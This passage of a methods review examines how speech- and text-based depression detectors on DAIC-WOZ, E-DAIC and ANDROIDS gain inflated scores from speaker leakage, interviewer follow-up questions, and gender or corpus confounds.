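Both training sets have 5,117 segments and differ only in that 14% of the second set comes from the people in the test. Yeh and colleagues compared three kinds of model. The first feeds the averaged final output of wav2vec 2.0 to a linear classifier. The second, called SLS, combines the outputs of all the network's layers. The third joins the embeddings of XLS-R, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, to the 88 eGeMAPS measurements. They also measured how often each model could identify the speaker among the 38 people, where guessing would be right 2.6% of the time.

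| Model | Pretrained network | Accuracy, familiar speakers | Accuracy, new speakers | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, linear | Frozen | 76.75% | 54.06% | 95.94% |
| wav2vec 2.0, linear | Fine-tuned | 97.65% | 58.74% | 90.95% |
| wav2vec 2.0, SLS | Frozen | 76.26% | 64.47% | 96.22% |
| wav2vec 2.0, SLS | Fine-tuned | 98.31% | 70.31% | 94.96% |
| XLS-R and eGeMAPS | Frozen | 62.32% | 57.28% | 8.26% |
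| XLS-R and eGeMAPS | Fine-tuned | 66.99% | 58.68% | 4.62% |

The fine-tuned linear model performs 39 percentage points worse on speakers who are not in its training data. Both conditions use the same test segments and the same amount of training data, so the drop must come from the absence of those speakers in training.

It is harder to say whether 58.74% shows any ability to detect depression. About 70% of DAIC-WOZ participants are not depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would beat the model on a typical sample. But this test set has only 38 people, who contributed different numbers of segments, and Yeh and colleagues don't report its class balance.

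An odd pair of results lets us work it out. One version of the fine-tuned XLS-R model has exactly the same scores with both training sets, an accuracy of 54.76% and a "macro-F1" of 0.7077. A model would get those scores by giving the same answer for all 714 segments, if that answer were right for 391 of them:

```
accuracy = 391 / 714 = 54.76%
F1 for the class it always names = 2 × 391 / (714 + 391) = 0.7077
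```

The right baseline is probably 54.76% rather than 70%, and the linear model beat it by four points. Each speaker contributes about 19 test segments, or 2.6 points, so correctly classifying two more speakers would be enough to produce that lead. The fine-tuned SLS model's 70.31% is more encouraging, but it also comes from a single split of the speakers.

The calculation also shows that the F1 column is unreliable. A model that always gives one answer here would have a macro-F1 of 0.354, since its F1 for the other class is zero. In six of the 24 rows, the reported macro-F1 is higher than the accuracy, which is impossible with two classes. Those rows may give the F1 for one class instead. The accuracies don't have this problem, and the comparison between familiar and new speakers doesn't depend on the F1 scores.

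Yeh and colleagues also argue that models which recognise speakers better score higher on depression detection. This holds between the wav2vec 2.0 and XLS-R models, but the XLS-R models may have trained badly, since one of them always gave the same answer. It doesn't hold among the wav2vec 2.0 models, where the frozen linear model identified more speakers than the fine-tuned one (96% against 91%) but was 21 points less accurate on depression. A likely reason is that fine-tuning can move the embeddings of depressed training speakers closer together, while a linear classifier on frozen embeddings can't change them.

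A classifier can benefit from training on a speaker's voice even if it can't identify the speaker, because it only has to assign the voice to the correct one of two groups. Yeh and colleagues used adversarial training, which penalises the network for keeping information about identity. The fine-tuned linear model's speaker identification fell to 67%, but its depression accuracy on speakers from the training data was still 94.78%.

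### Would familiarity be useful in a clinic?

Ishimaru and colleagues conclude that their model, trained and tested on the same speakers, could detect depression in returning patients, and Yeh and colleagues describe their familiar-speaker condition as a simulation of repeated diagnosis. A clinic would have earlier recordings of a returning patient, but it would want to know whether the patient's condition had changed. In DAIC-WOZ it never does, because the training and test segments come from the same interview and have the same label. A model that had memorised the voice of someone who was depressed in March would still classify them as depressed in September, even after a full recovery. To test whether models can detect depression in returning patients, researchers need recordings of the same people when depressed and when well.

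Because each person was interviewed only once, these experiments also can't separate the effects of the voice from those of the recording session. A person's segments share a microphone position, a level of background noise and perhaps a cold, as well as a voice. The 39 points measure the advantage of training on part of the same recording, and some of that advantage may not come from the voice.

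*The Illusion of Detection*, by Sha, Qualter and colleagues, shows the same mechanism with a much simpler classifier. The data came from Bridge2AI, a collection of recordings from clinics in North America, and everyone read the same short passage aloud. The researchers cut each recording in half and averaged 60 measurements of its frequencies over each half. They trained on the first halves and tested on the second. The classifier, k-nearest neighbours, gives each test item the majority label of the five most similar training items, so it only matches similar sounds.

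When none of the test speakers were in the training data, sensitivity was 0.42, specificity 0.68 and Youden's J 0.11, averaged over 50 random splits. When the same people could appear in both the training and test sets, sensitivity rose to 0.60 and J to 0.28, while specificity stayed the same. The leak was hard to see from accuracy alone, which rose only from 0.65 to 0.67, because few of the people were depressed and the model improved only at detecting them.

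The effect is much smaller than in Yeh and colleagues' experiment, as expected. Everyone said the same words, each person supplied only two items, and the averages discard most of what makes a voice distinctive. A neural network given dozens of segments per person has far more information about each voice.

### Leakage can also make the detector worse

Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, tested how a leaking model performs on new people. Their models estimated the PHQ-8 score instead of choosing between two classes. They set aside 20% of DAIC-WOZ participants for a final test and used the rest for training and for validation, which determined when training should stop. They split the training and validation data either by utterance, so that the same people appeared in both, or by person, and ran each version 25 times.

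Splitting the audio data by person gave a mean validation error of 4.98 points, while splitting it by utterance gave 3.60. On the held-out people the order reversed, with the model from the person split off by 5.00 points on average and the model from the leaking utterance split off by 5.37. Predicting the average training score for everyone would have given an error of 5.15.

So the leak made the model look better while making it worse, and Danylenko and Unold's training curves show why. They ended training once the validation error stopped falling, which happened early with a clean split. With a leaking split, learning the speakers' peculiarities kept reducing the validation error, so training continued and the model fitted those peculiarities more closely.

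The effect was weaker for transcripts, presumably because a few sentences of text identify the speaker less well than a few seconds of voice. The mean validation error fell only from 4.76 to 4.51 points, which was not statistically significant, and performance on new people didn't change. For models that used both sound and text, the validation error fell from 4.90 to 4.06.

### How many published studies leak

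Sha and colleagues checked 25 studies of depression detection from speech, all from one systematic review, and concluded that 12 (48%) had leakage or were at high risk of it. Danylenko and Unold checked 66 papers that estimate depression severity on DAIC-WOZ. They found leakage in six (9%) and could not rule it out in another 16 (24%) because the papers didn't explain their data processing well enough.

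The two teams used different standards of proof. For eight of their 12 studies, Sha and colleagues give direct evidence, such as published code that puts the same speakers in both sets. The evidence for the other four is circumstantial. One study cut its audio into 15-second segments and "likely" put segments from the same speaker in both sets. In two others, the error curves for training and validation were suspiciously similar. However, the model in one of these, by Rejaibi and colleagues, identified only 35% of the depressed people, which would be surprising if it had been trained on their recordings.

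The weakest case on Sha and colleagues' list is *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers’ Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement* (2022). In it, Ravi, Wang and colleagues train their depression model to be insensitive to who is speaking, but Sha and colleagues list the paper because the "entire paper focuses on identifying speakers". That training doesn't prove that the split was clean, but it is not evidence of a leak.

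Counting only direct evidence, the rates are 32% for Sha and colleagues and 9% for Danylenko and Unold. Adding the doubtful cases raises them to 48% and 33%, so the standard of proof explains part of the difference but not all of it. The kinds of study in each sample probably explain another part. Every study in Danylenko and Unold's sample had an official speaker-disjoint split available, whereas some of the leaks that Sha and colleagues found were in other datasets, including MODMA and a Thai collection. Danylenko and Unold also included models that take a whole transcript as input. With these models, pieces of one interview can't end up in both the training and test sets.

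Even careful readers can disagree about whether a particular study has leakage. Ishimaru and colleagues compare their random-split result with those of five earlier methods, which they present as having used the same setting. But Sha and colleagues found no evidence of leakage in one of the five, by Sardari and colleagues. If Sha and colleagues are right, Ishimaru and colleagues outperformed that method partly because their test was easier. The study by Ishimaru and colleagues is also among the 12, although it reports the result on new speakers alongside the inflated one.

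Sha and colleagues' figures don't support using high scores to identify the leaking studies. The average Youden's J is 0.57 for the 12 studies they flagged and 0.56 for the other 13. The highest value, 0.95, belongs to a study in which they found no evidence of leakage. The studies used different data and models, which could hide a real difference, and "no evidence" may only mean that a paper said little about its split. Still, it would be wrong to assume that repeated speakers explain all the high scores in this literature.

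Danylenko and Unold describe five papers in their sample as adequately documented, and all five used the official split. This is limited but useful evidence that papers that explain in detail how they split their data are less likely to have made this mistake.

### Shuffling the labels between people

Splitting by speaker prevents the leak, but it doesn't show how much an earlier score owed to it. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, devised a test that does. Working on Parkinson's disease, where phone apps collect many recordings from each person, they proposed the following procedure:

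```
1. Shuffle the labels between people. All of one person's recordings
   get the same new label.
2. Split the data, train and test exactly as in the original study.
3. Note the score, and repeat many times with new shuffles.
```

Each person still has exactly one label after shuffling, but it has nothing to do with illness. A classifier that recognises people can predict these labels if the same people appear in training and test, while one that detects only illness can't. If the median AUC over all the shuffles is well above 0.5, the classifier is recognising people. The baseline for the original score should then be the shuffled scores instead of 0.5, and the p-value for detecting the illness is the share of shuffled scores that equal or beat the original score.

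In one of their simulations, 20 imaginary people had 10 to 20 recordings each. The illness had no effect on the measurements, but each person's recordings resembled one another. Splitting at random by recording gave an AUC of 0.80, which would usually suggest a useful detector. Shuffling the labels gave a median AUC of 0.77, and 30% of the shuffles did at least as well as the real labels (p = 0.30). Almost the whole score came from recognising people. Splitting by person gave an AUC of 0.57, which was also consistent with chance.

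Another simulation added a strong effect of illness. The AUC was 0.97 when splitting by recording and 0.95 when splitting by person, and no shuffle of the labels did as well as the real labels. So a classifier tested on a leaking split may still have learned something about the illness, but its score can't show how much.

The test was a response to a dispute over how to split such data. Saeb and colleagues had argued in 2017 that random splitting by recording badly underestimates errors and that researchers should split by person. Little and colleagues replied that splitting by person can overestimate errors. If people vary greatly, the training data may include no one like the people in the test, and the model's errors then reflect that lack of variety. Both explanations predict a gap between the two splits, so the gap alone can't show which is right. Shuffling the labels can, because only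 a classifier that recognises people will do well on made-up labels.

Little and colleagues' objection still matters for a dataset as small as DAIC-WOZ, because a model that fails on 38 new people might do better after training on thousands. But that would be a reason to collect more speakers, since a clinic that screens people with the software will mostly test people it has never recorded.

The shuffling test can reveal that a classifier recognises individual speakers, but not that it relies on a cue shared by a whole group. In the earlier example of the hospital laptop and the university studio, shuffling the labels between people breaks the link between the laptop and the label as well as the link between the illness and the label. A classifier that relied entirely on laptop hiss would therefore do much better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, and this would be mistaken for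 detecting the illness.

The shuffling test can also require a lot of computation. Chaibub Neto and colleagues used 10,000 shuffles for the main test, which is practical for a small classifier with ten measurements but not for fine-tuning a large speech network. A few dozen shuffles would still be enough to tell a median near 0.5 from one near 0.8. Anyone who has published a high score from a random split could therefore check it without collecting more data.

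### Depression also changes the voice that identifies a person

In *Manifestation of depression in speech*, Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023) give evidence that a detector shouldn't ignore everything that identifies a speaker. They used "speaker embeddings" to detect depression, taken from networks that other researchers had trained to tell thousands of speakers apart. They didn't adjust these networks to the depression data, and no speaker appeared in both training and test.

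The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gives 0.50. Vocal Mind is a Canadian dataset of 514 people talking freely. The standard acoustic features come from the openSMILE toolkit.

| Inputs | DAIC-WOZ | Vocal Mind |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 embeddings | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Standard acoustic features | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Speaker embeddings | 0.63 | 0.57 |
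| Speaker embeddings and acoustic features | 0.66 | 0.64 |

These results are modest, since a balanced accuracy of 0.66 corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.32. But they come from new speakers, so the classifier can't have matched voices to labels it learned in training. The embeddings must have captured something about the voice that depressed people tended to share.

Speaker embeddings may separate depressed from healthy speakers without detecting depression, because they also reflect sex and age, which can differ between the groups. To check this, Dumpala and colleagues trained classifiers on sex and age alone, using Vocal Mind. The best F1 for the depressed class was 0.16, compared with 0.34 for the speaker embeddings, so sex and age don't explain the whole result. Other differences between the groups might, including how they were recorded.

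Dumpala and colleagues' other experiment is harder to explain that way because it compares recordings of the same person. It used recordings of 65 people made on different dates, between which their depression scores changed. The more a person's score had changed between two recordings, the less similar the embeddings were, and the more errors a speaker-recognition system made. Depression seems to alter some of the vocal properties that identify a speaker. However, few pairs of recordings had large changes in score, and those pairs may also have been further apart in time, which could make the voices less alike for other reasons.

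This benefit from adding speaker information seems to conflict with Zuo and Mak's results, in which removing it helped to detect depression. They built a network that compresses the speech while receiving the speaker's identity separately, so the compressed version has to contain less of that information. Adding the separate input raised macro-F1 on the official test set from 0.560 to 0.601.

The findings of Zuo and Mak and of Dumpala and colleagues are compatible because the two studies deal with different kinds of information about the speaker. Zuo and Mak discouraged their network from learning the peculiarities of 107 training speakers, which don't help it assess anyone else. Dumpala and colleagues' embeddings came from networks trained on thousands of other people, so they describe voices in terms that also apply to new speakers. In 2024, Ravi, Wang and colleagues took a similar position,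 writing that "some aspects" of speaker identity may not be relevant to depression. A model that kept no information about the speaker could not detect depression, because whether someone is depressed is information about the speaker.

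## The interviewer's questions as a cue

A detector that works from transcripts can pick up cues from the interviewer's questions. The interviewer asks about past treatment for depression when a participant mentions it, and moves on when they say they have never had any. A classifier can therefore infer the participant's answer from the next question. A speaker-disjoint split does not prevent this, because the interviewer asks new participants the same follow-up questions.

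### How a question gives away the answer

Interviews of this kind are semi-structured, meaning the main questions are fixed but the follow-ups depend on the answers. *SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the human-controlled version of Ellie, the operators' list of lines included 87 interview questions, 26 prompts to continue, such as "could you tell me more about that?", and 14 expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry".

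In the automatic version, rules replace the operators. Ellie asks its main questions in a mostly fixed order, and the rules choose the follow-ups. For example, an answer shorter than four seconds triggers a prompt to continue, and an answer full of negative words triggers "I'm sorry".

*A Demonstration of Dialogue Processing in SimSensei Kiosk* (Morbini, DeVault and colleagues, 2014) includes a sample conversation between Ellie and a user. Ellie asks whether the user has noticed any changes in behaviour or thoughts. The user says yes and, when asked for more, describes nightmares, lost sleep and having to force down food. Ellie expresses sympathy, then asks what the user is like after sleeping badly. Ellie's lines alone suggest that the user has problems, probably including poor sleep.

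An interviewer's prompts can reveal more about the participant when human operators control them than when rules do. DeVault and colleagues noticed that the operators seemed to time their prompts by what an answer implied, which the software could not reproduce. Ellie's lines in DAIC-WOZ therefore contain traces of the operators' judgement about the participant. DeVault and colleagues don't say whether the operators had seen the participants' questionnaire results.

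### Classifiers that see only Ellie's lines

Burdisso and colleagues measured how well classifiers could detect depression from Ellie's words alone. They used a Longformer, which is a language model built for long documents, and a graph network, which links words to the interviews they occur in and estimates how strongly each word indicates depression. They trained each classifier once on the participants' words and once on Ellie's, then tested both versions on the 35 development interviews.

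The table gives macro-F1 scores, with the number of misclassified people in brackets. The error counts follow from the F1 scores that Burdisso and colleagues report for each class. In the last column, a person counts as depressed only if both versions of the classifier flag them.

| Classifier | Participant's words | Ellie's words | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 (9) | 0.84 (5) | 0.79 (6) |
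| Graph network | 0.85 (5) | 0.88 (4) | 0.90 (3) |

The score of 0.90 was the highest anyone had reported on this dataset from text alone, and Burdisso and colleagues got it by deliberately exploiting the cue. But the graph network's three scores are only one interview apart. The researchers also tried 100 combinations of settings for each model and apparently chose the best by its score on the same 35 interviews. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that Ellie's words are more informative than the participant's.

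The position of the classifiers' cues within the interview is better evidence. Burdisso and colleagues drew heatmaps of where the words that the graph network associated with depression occurred in each conversation. These words were scattered throughout the participants' speech but formed narrow bands in Ellie's, usually a single one after the halfway point, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. Nearly all the depressed participants' interviews had such a band, and the healthy participants' interviews were clearly different.

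In interview 381, Ellie asks whether the participant has ever had a diagnosis of depression. The graph network did not use that question, which Ellie may ask healthy people too. It relied on just four other questions from the same part of the conversation, where Ellie then asks how long ago the diagnosis was and whether the participant still goes to therapy.

A further experiment supports the heatmaps. Burdisso and colleagues cut each interview in half and retrained the Longformer on each part. The model trained on Ellie's lines scored 0.84 with the second half, the same as with the whole interview, but only 0.60 with the first half. The gap was much smaller for the participants' words, with 0.67 for the first half and 0.73 for the second.

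These follow-ups reveal a person's history, whereas the PHQ-8 label covers the past two weeks. The participant in interview 381 describes being diagnosed at about age ten and having had no therapy since their teens. People with a history of depression are more likely to be depressed now, so the cue is of some use for prediction. But a detector that relied on it would tend to miss people in their first episode and flag people who had recovered.

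### Three datasets and two test sets

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison on DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS, and added results from the official test sets. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Interviews | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | Graph network, participant | Graph network, interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
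| ANDROIDS, average of five splits | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, development | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

In the earlier study, the Longformer's advantage from using Ellie's lines was 12 points on the DAIC-WOZ development interviews. Here it was 2 points on the same 35 people. On the test set the advantage reversed, and the interviewer-only version scored 0.53. Flagging a random 30% of people would score about 0.50, so that version had learned almost nothing that worked on new interviews.

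Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that uses context, such as the Longformer, may be less prone to the shortcut. That doesn't explain this result well, because the interviewer-only version could learn only from Ellie's lines. A simpler explanation is that the development scores were too high. They again chose each model's settings by its development score, and both versions of the graph network scored 26 points lower on the test set than on the development set.

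On the E-DAIC test set, the Longformer scored 0.56 from the interviewer's lines and 0.40 from the participant's. The gap mainly shows that the participant version failed, since 0.40 is worse than random guessing.

In the two English datasets, the heatmaps show that classifiers use the follow-up questions, but the test results don't show that this reliably beats using the participant's words. The shortcut could still mislead anyone comparing published systems. In Burdisso and colleagues' survey of earlier results on the development interviews, text systems that used only the participant's words scored 0.60 to 0.84, and those that also used Ellie's scored 0.77 to 0.86. Some of that difference may come from the follow-ups rather than better models.

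### What could carry the label in ANDROIDS

The ANDROIDS result is too large to dismiss as chance. A score of 0.98 means about two errors among 116 people, while the participant-only Longformer made roughly 24. The result is also surprising, because Tao and colleagues told the interviewers to speak as little as possible and to ask everyone the same questions about everyday life. The graph network relied mostly on questions about family, the past week and work.

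One possibility is that the amount of interviewer speech differs between the groups. Tao and colleagues report the average length of the recordings and of the participants' own speech, and subtracting one from the other gives the time left over:

```
depressed:  198.8 s − 176.4 s = 22.4 s
healthy:    268.0 s − 207.9 s = 60.1 s
```

The remainder includes pauses between turns as well as the interviewer's speech, but it is nearly three times as long for healthy people. A classifier might therefore be able to tell the groups apart using only the length of the interviewer's text or the number of questions. Tao and colleagues say that total recording length doesn't differ significantly between the groups. However, the 69-second difference is highly significant, at about five times the standard error calculated from their own averages and standard deviations.

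The interviewers may also have known who was a patient. Tao and colleagues recorded the patients during treatment and recruited the healthy speakers by word of mouth. An interviewer who knew that someone was ill might have phrased the question about work more gently, or ended the conversation sooner. If the two groups had different interviewers, a classifier could learn the interviewers' speech habits, but Tao and colleagues don't report who interviewed whom.

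A third possibility is that the transcripts contain traces of the recording conditions. ANDROIDS comes without transcripts, so Watawana and colleagues ran speech-recognition software on everything outside the participant's marked turns and treated the output as the interviewer's words. They did the same for E-DAIC, and one of the resulting lines is "Thanks for watching!", which the software probably produced from silence or noise rather than from anything Ellie said. If background noise differed between patients and healthy speakers, such errors could differ too, and a text classifier that relied on them would be using a recording cue.

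These explanations can be tested. A classifier given only the word count of the interviewer's text would show how much length contributes. Manual transcripts would remove the software's errors. Replacing each line with a code for the question asked would remove differences in wording.

### Talking about symptoms and sounding depressed

Deleting the interviewer's lines doesn't remove the questions' influence on the answers. Someone who talks about stopping therapy, for example, has usually just been asked about it. It therefore helps to distinguish symptom talk, such as saying that one can't sleep, from manner of speaking, such as talking slowly or in a monotone. Symptom talk is a self-report, like the questionnaire that supplies the label. Manner of speaking could add information that the questionnaire doesn't contain, and could in principle reveal depression even in a conversation about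 the weather.

Ishikawa and Duke tested which of these affects the output of E-DAIC models. They had a language model grade each stretch of a participant's speech from 0 (nothing related to depression) to 3 (strong, direct signs of depression in the speaker). They used the grades to build two slices for each person, one with a lot of symptom talk and one with little, each containing at least 10 seconds of speech. They compared a classifier's estimated probability of depression on the two slices. Both slices come from the same person, who has a single label, so differences between people can't explain a change in the estimated probability.

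The text model's score was 0.42 higher on the symptom-dense slices, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the audio model's score hardly changed (−0.004). For the 132 people with both text and audio slices, the text model's score rose by 0.41 more than the audio model's, averaged over five training runs. Ishikawa and Duke randomly flipped the sign of each person's difference 5,000 times to see how often chance would produce such a gap. The p-value was 0.0002 in every run, about the lowest this test can give.

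They don't report the shift separately for depressed and healthy people, but the average rise of 0.42 is too large to come from depressed people alone. The text comparison covers all 275 participants, 86 of them depressed. Even if every depressed person's score had risen from 0 to 1, the average would have risen by only 0.31. Healthy people's scores must also have risen, by at least 0.16 on average. So the text model responds partly to the topic, whether or not the speaker is depressed.

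The flat audio result is harder to interpret, because it shows that the audio model is insensitive to symptom talk but not that it can detect depression. A model that had learned nothing and gave everyone roughly the same score would also show no change. The result would be reassuring if the audio model detected depression well, because it would then be doing so from the voice, whatever the topic.

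Ishikawa and Duke acknowledge that the result also depends on the automatic grading. A different rubric might produce a larger or smaller shift. The rubric's highest grade is for direct signs of depression in the speaker, so a good detector that works from words should respond to those passages to some extent.

### The case for keeping the questions

Researchers who include the interviewer's questions argue that the questions supply context. "Yes" or "not really" is hard to interpret without the question, and a participant who says "about two years" might be describing an illness or a job. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) describes a system that pairs each question with the answers that follow it, but treats the answers as the main evidence. This approach follows Burdisso and colleagues' warning, although the follow-up questions remain in the input.

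Clinicians also treat a history of depression as evidence. For *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025), researchers wrote symptom summaries of the DAIC-WOZ interviews. After discussions with a psychiatrist, they required a step recording whether the participant had a history of depression. A psychiatrist who learned of an earlier diagnosis could legitimately take it into account.

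Ishikawa and Duke say that a model's reliance on symptom talk is "not necessarily invalid", because clinical interviews are about mood, sleep and appetite. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024) compares GPT-4's estimates of individual symptoms with people's self-reports. The correlation was 0.18 higher, on average, for symptoms that people mentioned explicitly than for those GPT-4 had to infer. But people mentioned the symptom explicitly in only about a quarter of instances, so a system that relied on explicit statements alone would have little evidence to use.

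Ishikawa and Duke also defend their use of the full dialogue by pointing out that their language model, which reached an AUC of 0.825 by itself, was not trained on E-DAIC labels, so it can't have learned which of Ellie's questions go with depression in that dataset. That rules out the learned shortcut, but any competent reader, human or machine, can still tell from "How long ago were you diagnosed?" that the person has had a diagnosis. Giving the same model only Ellie's lines would show how much it gains from them.

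*Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 1,108 ordinary visits to primary care clinics near Seattle, made between 2002 and 2006. A questionnaire identified 253 of the patients as depressed, but few had come about depression, and the doctors followed no script. The table shows the AUC for a simple classifier trained on text embeddings and for a language model asked for a probability without any training on the dataset.

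| Text | Trained classifier | Untrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Patient only | 0.720 | 0.736 |
| Doctor and staff only | 0.711 | 0.743 |
| Both | 0.740 | 0.774 |

The doctors' and staff's words were about as informative as the patients' words, and combining the two was slightly better than using either alone. (A third method, which counts words by category, did poorly on each side alone but reached 0.742 on both together.) So the cue also occurs outside Ellie's script, since clinicians' responses to their patients carry information too.

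From the first 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, the language model reached an AUC of 0.675 on the patient's speech and only 0.587 on the doctor's. The doctor's words became more useful as the visit went on, which fits the explanation that the doctor was reacting to the patient. But a family doctor may already know about a patient's earlier depression or see an antidepressant in the records, and Chen and colleagues don't separate these possibilities. Their software also sometimes confused the speakers, so some of the patients' words may have ended up in the doctors' text.

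### When the cue is legitimate and when it is circular

Using the interviewer's questions is reasonable under two conditions. The clinic that uses the detector must choose follow-up questions the same way as the interviewers in the training data did, and the interviewer must know nothing about the patient except what the patient says in the interview. The follow-ups then reflect only the patient's answers, and they relate to those answers in the clinic as they did in the training data.

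The automatic Ellie could meet both conditions, because its rules would be the same in a clinic and it responds only to the person in front of it. It is less clear that the human-controlled version could, because a detector trained on it may depend on the operators' judgement, which a clinic could reproduce only by employing similar operators. Even replacing the operators with the automatic rules changes when Ellie prompts and sympathises.

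ANDROIDS may fail the second condition. If its interviewers treated known patients differently, the classifier recovered a diagnosis that somebody had already made and would be no use for screening undiagnosed people. The interviews in *Reading between the Lines* (2026) are a better model. All 154 people, including the healthy ones, came from the same German clinic population and had the same routine interview as part of dementia screening. The interviewers therefore couldn't tell the groups apart by how they had been recruited, although they might still have seen referral notes.

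A different kind of circularity arises when the interview produces the label. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) call this a "mirror" evaluation in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. They gave 110 people recruited at a university two interviews. One covered their lives in general, including work, relationships, sleep and health. The other consisted of ten diagnostic questions about depression, and the score was the number of symptoms present. Language models then estimated that score from each transcript.

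GPT-4 Turbo's estimates correlated with the true score at 0.90 when based on the diagnostic interview and 0.57 when based on the life history. But the 0.90 mostly measures whether a model can find ten answers in a transcript and add them up. When Li and colleagues compared the estimates with a separate depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.55, so the diagnostic interview's apparent advantage disappeared. The diagnostic score itself correlated with the PHQ-9 at only 0.58, which left little room for a model to do better.

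DAIC-WOZ is less circular than the diagnostic interview because its label comes from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that participants completed separately. But in the same visit, participants answered questions about topics such as sleep both on the questionnaire and with Ellie. A model that predicts PHQ-8 scores from what participants say about their symptoms is therefore partly matching one self-report with another.

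Li and colleagues' life-history result suggests that detectors don't need a list of diagnostic questions. The interview covered sleep and eating, but leaving out either symptom changed the correlation by no more than about 0.04. It also asked about mental health, so the models may still have relied on what people said about their illness rather than how they spoke.

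## Gender and source corpus as cues

Women are more often depressed than men, and a speaker's gender is usually easy to tell from the voice. A classifier can therefore beat guessing by giving women's voices higher scores, without detecting any sign of depression. Merging datasets can make language a similar cue. Suppose researchers combine an Italian dataset in which half the speakers are depressed with a Mandarin one in which a tenth are. A classifier that can tell the languages apart can then rank depressed speakers above healthy ones more often than not by giving Italian speakers higher scores.

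A classifier can use group membership as a cue for depression whenever it can recognise the group from the recording and the prevalence of depression differs between groups. A speaker-disjoint split does not prevent this. If women in the training set are labelled "depressed" more often than men, the classifier can learn to associate female voices with that label and apply the association to women in the test set.

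### What group membership alone is worth

Polak and colleagues calculated how well a program could identify depression using only the corpus each person came from. The program gives each person a score equal to the prevalence of depression in that person's corpus. Its AUC is the proportion of all possible pairs of one depressed and one healthy person in which the depressed person has the higher score, with ties counting as half.

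```
Group k has P_k depressed people, N_k healthy people and prevalence p_k.
P and N are the totals over all groups.

         sum of P_j × N_k where p_j > p_k  +  ½ × sum of P_j × N_k where p_j = p_k
AUC  =  ---------------------------------------------------------------------------

P × N
```

The formula works for any grouping, including gender. In *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, Bailey and Plumbley counted 17 depressed women out of 44 (39%) in the DAIC-WOZ training set, and 14 depressed men out of 63 (22%). The program scores women higher because of this difference.

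```
all pairs:                      31 × 76             = 2,356
depressed woman, healthy man:   17 × 49             =   833   right
same gender:                    17 × 27 + 14 × 49   = 1,145   tie
depressed man, healthy woman:   14 × 27             =   378   wrong

AUC = (833 + 1,145 / 2) / 2,356 = 0.60
```

Flagging every woman as depressed would correctly identify 17 of the 31 depressed people and clear 49 of the 76 healthy ones, giving a Youden's J of 0.19. The balanced accuracy, (1 + J) / 2, is 0.60, which is within the range of 0.55 to 0.66 that Dumpala and colleagues got from audio on DAIC-WOZ.

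However, the gender difference varies widely across the official DAIC-WOZ splits. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for the test set. In the last column of this table, women always get the higher score, as they would from a model trained on the training set.

| DAIC-WOZ | Women depressed | Men depressed | Gender-only AUC |
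|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 17 of 44 (39%) | 14 of 63 (22%) | 0.60 |
| Development | 7 of 19 (37%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 0.53 |
| Test | 7 of 24 (29%) | 7 of 23 (30%) | 0.49 |
| All | 31 of 87 (36%) | 26 of 102 (25%) | 0.56 |

A detector that learns the gender cue from the training interviews gains almost nothing on the development set and nothing on the test set. However, the cue can raise scores in studies that ignore the official split and cross-validate on the training interviews or on all 189 interviews.

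### Do detectors use gender?

A depression detector that uses pitch can easily pick up gender. In *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024) ranked the 88 eGeMAPS measurements on the 107 training interviews, once by how well they indicated depression and once by how well they separated women from men. Four of the five best measurements for depression described pitch, and the fifth described a resonance of the vocal tract. All five were also among the 20 best for gender. Some of them may have ranked highly for depression only because more of the women than the men were depressed. Ranking the measurements again within each gender would show whether this was the reason.

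To test the effect on a detector, Bailey and Plumbley rebuilt DepAudioNet, an earlier neural network that takes a spectrogram as input. The spectrogram records how much energy the sound has in each of 40 frequency bands over time. Bailey and Plumbley suspected that spectrograms emphasise pitch and vocal-tract properties that reveal gender, so they also built a version that takes the raw sound wave. They trained each network on the original data and then on a balanced set with 14 people in each of the four combinations of gender and label, matching the number of depressed men in the original data.

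Balancing lowered the spectrogram network's macro-F1 on the development set from 0.627 to 0.539. The raw-audio networks changed less, and two of the four improved. Bailey and Plumbley concluded that gender bias can inflate reported scores and that raw audio may be more robust to it.

The F1 scores for each gender and class can also be used to estimate how many women and men each network flagged. A perfectly accurate network would flag 37% of the women and 31% of the men in the development set. The two versions of each network differ in how quickly the learning rate falls during training.

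| Network | Macro-F1, original | Macro-F1, balanced | Women flagged, original | Women flagged, balanced | Men flagged, original | Men flagged, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, version 1 | 0.627 | 0.539 | 61% | 30% | 12% | 22% |
| Spectrogram, version 2 | 0.634 | 0.549 | 56% | 34% | 16% | 30% |
| Raw audio, one filter layer, version 1 | 0.604 | 0.609 | 61% | 28% | 16% | 42% |
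| Raw audio, one filter layer, version 2 | 0.619 | 0.641 | 68% | 13% | 14% | 38% |
| Raw audio, two filter layers, version 1 | 0.648 | 0.617 | 51% | 18% | 10% | 34% |
| Raw audio, two filter layers, version 2 | 0.658 | 0.630 | 43% | 33% | 5% | 48% |

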